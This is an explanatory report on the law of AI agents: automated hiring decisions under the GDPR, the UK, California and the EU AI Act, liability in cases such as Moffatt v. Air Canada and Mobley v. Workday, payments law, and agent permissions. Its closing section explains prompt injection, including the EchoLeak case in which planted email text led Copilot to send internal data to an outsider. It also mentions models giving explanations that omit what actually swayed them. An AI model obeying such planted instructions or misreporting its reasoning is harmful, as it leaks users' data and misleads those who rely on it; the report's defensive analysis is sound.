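Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced group more than half the time. *Automation bias* (2012), a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt of earlier studies, mostly of medical software, found a smaller effect. In the studies that could be pooled, wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

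In three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. A manager who approves an agent's shortlist without checking it might have done the same with a junior recruiter's. But only the agent's shortlist raises a problem under Article 22, because a junior recruiter is a human decision-maker.

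In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people and found that they relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing its suggestion. Participants liked these designs least. The hiring manager could similarly read each application before seeing its score, which is easy to arrange but slow. The company could also add a few applications with deliberately wrong scores and see whether she notices.

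These experiments show that human approval is a weak safeguard on its own, but they do not define the legal test. Article 22 does not require a reviewer to catch any particular share of errors, and a careful manager who is sometimes misled is still involved in the decision.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

An applicant whom the agent rejected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in a case about the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month.

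The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

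For the transport planner's job, a useful answer might say that the applicant scored 61, that the cut-off was 74, and that the agent counted two years of relevant experience when four would have put her on the shortlist. A credit-scoring company can work this out from its formula. An agent that runs on a language model has no such formula, and the reasons it gives may not describe the procedure "actually applied". *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that an irrelevant pattern in their instructions could sway models, which then wrote plausible explanations that left it out.

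A better method is to run the scoring again with one fact in the application changed. Because the same model can give different scores to the same application, the company should score the original and the changed application several times each and compare the averages. It can do this only if it still has the application, the instructions and access to the same version of the model. The AEPD counts non-repeatable behaviour among the vulnerabilities that come with an agent's autonomy, and a company that cannot reproduce a score will struggle to explain it.

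### Actions that are not decisions about people

Much of what an agent does automatically falls outside Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that looks for events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. The agent processes personal data automatically, but it makes no decision that significantly affects anyone.

Actions outside Article 22 can still do serious harm. The AEPD warns that letting an agent send information by email or file transfer can compromise confidentiality. Suppose that at step 5 the agent attaches the spreadsheet of all 400 applicants to a rejection email. The agent has made no decision about those people under Article 22, so the article gives them no right to human intervention. But the company must deal with a personal data breach and possibly inadequate security.

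The regulator wants organisations to plan from the start for ways to reverse certain actions. The company can correct a mistaken rejection by inviting the applicant after all, if the job is still open, but it cannot reliably take back an email. Holding outgoing messages for an hour, or barring attachments from rejection emails, would do more to prevent harm from a mistaken email than asking the manager to approve the shortlist.

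### The UK and California

The main rules on automated decisions now differ widely in where they start and when they apply.

| Rule | Starting point | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Permitted with safeguards; stricter for special category data | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Permitted with notice, access and, in some cases, an opt-out | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using it |
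| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as recruitment | Permitted if provider and deployer meet their duties | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. An organisation may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on almost any lawful basis, including ordinary legitimate interests but not the new "recognised legitimate interests". It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A company in Leeds could therefore let its agent reject all 380 applicants without human involvement, as long as it offered them these safeguards.

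The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on special category data. It could therefore cover many agents that read whole CVs. If an applicant mentions a disability, the company may be unable to show that the model ignored it. Removing such details before the scoring step would help, though indirect clues would remain.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and employers seem to misjudge this. According to Chambers, the ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions and need more safeguards than they have. NAVEX, a compliance software company, dates the ICO's report to 31 March 2026. The ICO also consulted on draft guidance until 29 May, and Tech Jack Solutions' *UK ICO Opens AI Decision-Making Consultation* (2026) says the main practical question for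 employers is what counts as "meaningful human involvement".

In a release of 29 May 2026, the ICO listed its planned statutory code and separate guidance on agents among its priorities for 2026/27. Rijo notes that automated decision-making is one of the six themes in the ICO's October call for evidence.

The British approach gives companies less reason to have a manager approve decisions without reviewing them, because they no longer need to pretend that a manager decides. Its disadvantage is that the safeguards mostly depend on rejected applicants, who have to read the notice, suspect a mistake and challenge the decision. Many people who receive a rejection email apply elsewhere instead.

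The California privacy agency's rules under the CCPA cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about employment, housing, lending, education or health care. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that were already using this technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

The rules specify more precisely than the GDPR what a human reviewer must do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager who approves a shortlist in bulk does not do this analysis, so the rules cover the agent. The company must therefore notify applicants before using the agent and, on request, explain how it worked and how its output affected them.

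Employers must generally let applicants opt out. They need not do so if they use the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job, and it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Anti-discrimination law applies separately, whether or not a human is involved. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing a software vendor over its screening tools.

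### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission's digital omnibus would loosen the EU rule on solely automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would replace a general ban with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use, because a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

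Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the proposals to four past disputes. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence in the deactivation case, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The hiring company could make a similar argument about its 400 applications. The institute has a clear interest in workers' rights, but its reading follows from the wording of the proposal. The drivers would still have had the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, because the Commission did not propose to remove them.

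Another part of the package could make decisions harder to challenge. The study argues that it would give employers more grounds to refuse a worker's request for personal data if the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would want the data for that reason.

The member states have been less enthusiastic. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, because the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes the article as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it appears to keep the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take.

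The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) focus on other matters, such as AI training and cookies. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the institutions will negotiate a final text. Until the new law applies, companies must follow the existing Article 22.

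### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act regulates the software as a product, and most of its demanding rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include AI intended for purposes listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The list also covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

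An exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. An agent that only copied applications into a standard form, as in step 1, might qualify. An agent that also scored applicants would not qualify, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document how it works, and design it so that it records events automatically and people can oversee it. The provider must also check that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI on its existing workforce.

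The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Logs can help test whether the oversight is real. If they show that the manager approved 380 rejections within a minute of opening the list, the company will find it hard to argue that she reviewed them.

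These duties apply even when a human makes the final decision, which closes a gap in the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies in such cases, and entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An employer could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager seriously review every application, but it would still have to explain how the agent's score contributed.

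Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight provisions fit poorly with agents, which are intended to work largely without people. They also point out that its accuracy requirements depend on a clear standard for a correct answer, which some tasks lack. For example, when an agent allocates limited housing assistance, no single allocation is unambiguously right. Hiring has the same problem, because the company never learns how well the 380 rejected applicants would have done the job. The objection to oversight is less convincing for hiring, because the agent can easily stop before step 5 and wait. It would be more convincing for an agent that assigned work to drivers every few seconds.

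None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but EU lawmakers postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, and the amendment took effect in July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Agent providers often replace the underlying model, so they may have to argue about whether a new model is a significant change.

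Some of the Act already applies. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this to recruitment, so an agent interviewing applicants by video could not legally rate their enthusiasm from their faces.

### When nobody chose the purpose in advance

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*. This works well for software sold to screen CVs, but a manager at a company without such software might ask its office agent to "pick the best 20" from a folder of applications. The use would become high-risk only with that request, because the provider sold the agent as a general assistant and the employer introduced it for office work.

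Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk rules by stating a harmless purpose, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use the agent. The first reading gives providers certainty, since they cannot predict every request, but it also lets them sell a product that can obviously screen applicants while taking no responsibility for that use.

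The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 are stricter. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a provider whose website showed the office agent ranking CVs could not rely on a clause in its terms that forbids this use.

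Another answer is that the deployer is responsible. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the office agent's provider has properly excluded recruitment, the manager's request could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to produce technical documentation for an agent it did not build. Whether a single prompt changes a system's intended purpose is debatable, but a standing instruction to screen every application probably does.

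The July amendment is meant to make this workable by requiring the original provider to help. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the provider must share sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. That exclusion can therefore free the provider from the high-risk rules and from the duty to help a customer who adapts the system anyway.

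The Commission's reading is the most sensible of these, because the provider knows most about the agent and can control what it does. It would be even better if providers had to back up an exclusion with technical limits, such as making the agent decline requests to rank applicants. Such limits would sometimes fail, and they would annoy people by blocking harmless requests, such as sorting applications by date. The safest course for an employer is to decide in advance whether its office agent may handle recruitment at all and, if not, to block its access to the applications folder.

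## Who is liable when an agent gives false information, makes a bad purchase or causes harm?

An AI agent cannot be liable, because the law does not treat it as a person. Anyone who suffers a loss has to claim against the agent's user, its deployer, the agent provider or the model company. Deployers are generally liable for what their agents tell customers, and users usually have to pay for what their agents buy. Liability for harm to third parties is harder to predict, because it depends on the type of harm and the country.

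Lawyers also use the word "agent" for a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. A human agent who goes beyond her instructions is sometimes personally liable. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article from the law firm Proskauer, points out that software cannot share liability in this way.

### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full price for a return trip from Vancouver to Toronto and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

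In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

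Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

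The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better, because the claim depends on negligence.

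Suppose a booking site's chatbot wrongly tells the office agent that a room in Lisbon is refundable. The site would struggle to blame its chatbot, but the employer would have to show that it relied on the statement. No employee read it, but a court would probably treat the agent's reliance as the employer's, since the law already treats contracts the agent makes as the employer's.

### Contracts made by software

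In the United States, the main law on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate or respond to an action without human review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine", and the program is a tool of the person who uses it.

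The federal E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15, § 7001*, 2010) likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. It adds the condition that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines when it is.

These rules bind sellers as well as buyers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the company's offices and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost. Under UETA, a seller could not undo those sales just because software had made them.

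Proskauer sees a weakness in the reference to "programing and use", which seems to assume that the programmer and the user want the same thing. A developer could program a shopping agent to favour a partner shop even when another shop offers better value. The user would probably still be bound to the shop, but she would have a stronger complaint against the developer. The European Commission addressed this problem in its proposed Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026. According to the payments company Chargeflow (2026), Article 26 would cover consumer contracts made by AI agents and require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council.

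### A booking for the wrong month

Suppose the travellers work in Chicago, and the employee asks for two days in Lisbon in May. Her agent books the trip for March at a non-refundable rate. UETA has a rule on errors, but it mainly helps people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software.

| How the mistake happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The employee typed "March" on the booking site herself, and the site gave her no chance to correct it | She can cancel if she promptly reports the error, returns anything she received and has not benefited from the booking |
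| She typed "March" herself and then approved a confirmation screen showing March | UETA's special rule does not apply, and she is probably bound |
| She asked for May, but her agent booked March | The special rule does not apply, because her own software made the mistake |
| Her agent requested May, but the booking site's software recorded March | She has a good case under the ordinary law of mistake |

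A different rule would apply if the two sides had agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors. A party that followed the procedure could avoid being bound by the mistaken booking if the other party had not followed it and would have caught the error by doing so. Few hotel bookings involve such an agreement.

In the third case, the employer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party was mistaken, American courts rarely release it from the contract unless the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A booking for March looks normal to a hotel. But if the agent had added "for the conference on 12 May" to its request, the employer could argue that the hotel should have noticed the mistake.

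When software deals with software, it is hard to say who knew what. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software knew when he wrote it, and refused to cancel the trades for mistake. That approach suits programs that follow fixed rules, but it would be less useful for an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that produced the agent's decision.

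The employer will therefore probably pay for the March room and then consider a claim against the agent provider. European contract law varies by country but would often lead to the same result. Even a private traveller could not use the EU's 14-day right to cancel an online purchase, because it excludes hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

### When is a payment unauthorised?

A cardholder who cannot cancel a purchase may ask the bank for a refund. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that US consumers who give their bank proper notice typically lose at most $50 on unauthorised credit card payments and $500 on unauthorised debit payments. But an agent's bad purchases are usually authorised, and these limits don't apply to authorised payments.

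The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, govern debit payments. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without her actual authority and she receives no benefit from it. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. She can end that presumption for future payments by telling her bank that the agent no longer has her permission.

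| What happened | US consumer debit account | EU consumer account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card details | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| Her agent had her login and booked the wrong month | Presumed authorised | Authorised, if she consented in the way agreed with her bank |
| She asked for running shoes under $100, and her agent bought a pair for £250 | Presumed authorised | Open to dispute, unless she approved the amount |
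| Her agent paid after she had told the bank to stop accepting its payments | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled, but the CBA, a trade association for American consumer banks, concluded from a symposium that it is unclear how existing protections apply to payments by agents. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could have to cover agents' mistakes. Goodwin's view seems more convincing when a user has given an agent her login, because she either shared her credentials with another party or, if the software is only her tool, made the payment herself. Liability is less certain when the bank itself agreed to enforce a spending limit and the agent exceeded it.

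Under the EU's payment directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, and all of it if she was grossly negligent. A bank might argue that giving an agent her password was negligent. However, the bank must prove that she authorised the payment or was at fault, and a record of someone using her login is not necessarily enough.

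According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, PSD2's requirement of two forms of proof can block an agent's payment. If the employee approves the hotel's name and the price on her phone, she has authorised the payment, even if she overlooked the month.

Companies have less protection than consumers. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, and PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree to drop several of its rules. An American company that gives ten or more employees credit cards from the same bank can agree to liability above the usual $50 limit, although the employees keep that limit. Card networks have their own dispute procedures, but a hotel that supplied exactly the room the agent ordered has a strong defense if the customer disputes the charge. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for companies that run agent platforms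 but no separate rules for disputes about agents' purchases.

### Mobley v. Workday

People harmed by an agent may have no contract with anyone involved. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to manage recruitment, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself in a federal court in California, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

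US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they can also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's lawsuit proceed on the theory that Workday, the company, was such an agent. He had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to it, namely rejecting applicants. As evidence that software was making these decisions, Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants' Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) mentions rejection emails that Mobley received in the middle of the night. The judge declined to distinguish between software and human decision-makers because she thought doing so would "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

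The theory does not cover every supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats the reasoning that a vendor performs no delegated function if its software merely applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". A provider that sold an agent to screen the 400 applicants for the transport planner's job could be at risk of liability, but the provider of a general office agent would have a better defence if a manager had told the agent to remove everyone without a certificate.

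That order, of 16 May 2025, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. They allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it to. Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring such claims under the federal age law, but HR Dive reports that the judge rejected this argument early in 2026. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

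On 22 June 2026, a California federal court held that Workday can be directly liable under the state's discrimination law for what it does on an employer's behalf. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are also liable. The law can also apply to applicants outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California.

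The case is still far from a verdict. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

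If that comparison is right, it weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections, but applicants' accounts of being rejected or ignored are a crude way to measure bias. Workday's own bias tests might be better evidence, but Law360 reports that the judge let the company withhold them as legally privileged. The court is scheduled to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

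### Laws against blaming the AI

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers everyone from the model's developer to its user. Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, added it to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else's carelessness.

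Suppose the office agent deletes a supplier's shared folder. The employer cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion. That second argument depends on evidence about what the employer knew or should have known. The 290 reports of mishandled files examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* would make it hard to call such a deletion unforeseeable.

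Similarly, a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defects in their products, even if they took every reasonable care. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. Claims over earlier products remain under the 1985 law. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

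A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product, but not if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a security update, within their control. If the model inside an agent is defective and causes the harm, both the agent provider and the model company can be liable.

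Claimants can prove their case more easily than in an ordinary lawsuit. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company then has to rebut it.

The directive would still do little for the travellers to Lisbon. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. An agent that erased the employee's family photographs might lead to a claim. Paying for a room in the wrong month would not, because the loss is purely financial. Leaking the colleague's impairment would not be enough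 either, since under the directive's recitals privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those losses. It covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims of financial loss or discrimination therefore depend on other EU rules and on the laws of 27 countries, which have different requirements for proof.

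### Damages for privacy breaches

The colleague has a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for material and non-material damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that claimants must show actual damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

A 2025 judgment against a German bank, Quirin Privatbank, concerned a mistake like those agents typically make. An employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. The court held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the applicant proves that he had them and that the breach caused them.

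Under Article 82, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. After the publisher juris sent advertising to a lawyer who had objected, it tried to blame an employee for ignoring its instructions. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that this was not enough to escape liability. A controller that blamed its software agent for ignoring instructions would probably fail too, since it has at least as much control over the agent's tools as over an employee's.

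Processors are liable only if they broke the GDPR's duties for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the colleague can claim the full amount from any of them, and that organisation can then recover the others' shares.

Compensation is usually small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for people who had lost control of their data when outsiders collected it from Facebook. At that rate, a company whose agent emailed out the details of 400 applicants would owe €40,000 if everyone claimed and proved damage. Health data could justify higher awards. Few people will sue over €100 on their own, so the company's total bill depends largely on whether they can bring a claim together.

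American law varies more. California lets consumers claim damages within a range set by law, originally $100 to $750 per incident, when poor security exposes certain types of data, including medical information. Elsewhere, people often have to show concrete harm before a federal court will hear their case.

### How should the loss be divided?

Most of these rules rest on fault, so whoever was careless pays. This rewards companies that test their agents and restrict what they can do. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin see AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would judge the people responsible for them by objective standards of care. But a victim usually cannot see the logs or instructions that would prove carelessness, and sometimes an agent does harm even though everyone was careful. Courts can deal with missing evidence by making the defendant prove it was not at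 fault, as Article 82 does, but fault rules still leave victims uncompensated when nobody was careless.

Strict liability compensates those victims. Critics say it could make companies withdraw useful agents, and that providers would pay for harm caused by customers who gave an agent far too much access. Limiting strict liability to defects, as the EU does, partly answers these objections. A provider can also spread the cost of rare failures across its customers through prices and insurance, whereas a victim bears the whole loss alone.

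A third approach would treat a deployer like an employer, which has to pay when its staff negligently injure someone in the course of their work. Anat Lior (2020) has argued for applying this principle to AI. The analogy is imperfect because an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and software owes nobody a duty of care. A court could instead ask whether a human assistant who did the same thing would have been negligent. That test would work for an email sent to the wrong client, but it is less helpful for mistakes that no human would make.

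For most everyday harm, the employer analogy seems the fairest starting point, because the deployer chose the agent, benefits from it and is the party an outsider can identify. But a small company that cannot test a model also needs a realistic way to recover its losses from the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which several companies each control part of an agent, and they doubt that duties to disclose information will solve it. Joint liability, as under the GDPR, at least means the victim does not have to work out which company made the mistake.

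### Providers' terms

Whether a deployer or user can recover anything often depends on the contract. Goodwin sees the greater legal risk in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them, because the rules for those disputes are less settled than the rules for banks. Proskauer found that the terms of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the provider (cover its costs) if someone else sued over their use of the device.

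OpenAI's December 2024 terms for consumers outside Europe provided the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could therefore recover at most $240, which might not cover a two-night hotel stay. Business users also had to indemnify OpenAI. Otter similarly tells its account holders to obtain the necessary permissions, which leaves them to deal with people who object to being recorded.

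Providers can argue that contracts let the parties put each risk on whoever can manage it most cheaply, and that a $20 service cannot insure every purchase its users make. That argument is reasonable when two large companies negotiate, but a consumer can only accept the terms or go without the service. Competition may improve those terms. Proskauer notes that the major AI companies began protecting customers against copyright claims over AI output in 2023, and suggests that similar promises could follow for agents.

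The law also limits the effect of terms. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that are hidden on a website or grossly unfair. In the EU, consumers can challenge unfair standard terms, and no contract can exclude a manufacturer's liability under the Product Liability Directive. Terms bind only the people who accept them. The colleague never accepted any, so a cap on what the employer can recover from the agent provider does not reduce what he can claim from either the employer or the provider.

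## What keeps an agent within its permission, and what proves it?

An instruction to book a trip defines an agent's permission, but what the agent is able to do depends on the data, tools and logins an organisation gives it, and on whether a person must approve irreversible steps. Tighter limits reduce leaks, but agents also finish fewer tasks. In most of the recent tests described below, task scores fell by 3 to 19 points out of 100. Regulators also want evidence that the limits work, and collecting it creates more records about people.

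### How outsiders can misuse an agent's access

The Lisbon agent uses the employee's login, so it can open every message she can. If it misreads her request or follows someone else's instructions, the mail server will still return the messages because the login is valid.

Outsiders can use *prompt injection* to make an agent follow their instructions, by planting text in material it reads. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are instructions. The AEPD distinguishes direct injection, which someone types into the agent, from indirect injection, which someone hides in an email, a PDF or a web page. The user doesn't have to click on anything. Planted text can also enter the agent's long-term memory and affect a later task.

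Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could pick up that email and send internal data to the outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. Copilot had permission to read the employee's mail throughout, so an authorisation check alone would not have detected the attack.

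Newer models resist many of these attacks. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), planted text reached an OpenAI GPT model in 141 of 144 test sessions, and the model never tried to carry out the attacker's instructions. But that text was fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep rewording it until it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore argues that defences inside the model are unlikely to reliably stop powerful attackers. It recommends treating the model as an unreliable part and building the safeguards into the software around it.

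### The Rule of 2

The AEPD recommends a simple minimum safeguard called the Rule of 2. Google's Chromium browser project set out the original version in 2021, and Meta and others have adapted it for agents. An agent may combine any two of the following, but not all three:

1. It processes input that nobody has checked.
2. It has access to sensitive information.
3. It acts without human supervision.

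The regulator's example is an agent that answers email automatically. Anyone can write to it, so a message may contain an attack. It can search the user's systems without restriction, and it sends replies by itself. This configuration breaks the rule. Changing the agent's long-term memory or copying sensitive data to another company system also counts under the rule, just as sending a reply does.

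The employer could bring the email agent within the rule in three ways.

| The agent keeps | The employer removes | Result for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input and sensitive data | Unsupervised action | It drafts replies from the user's files, and she decides whether to send them |
| Sensitive data and unsupervised action | Unchecked input | It replies automatically, but only to content whose integrity the company can guarantee |
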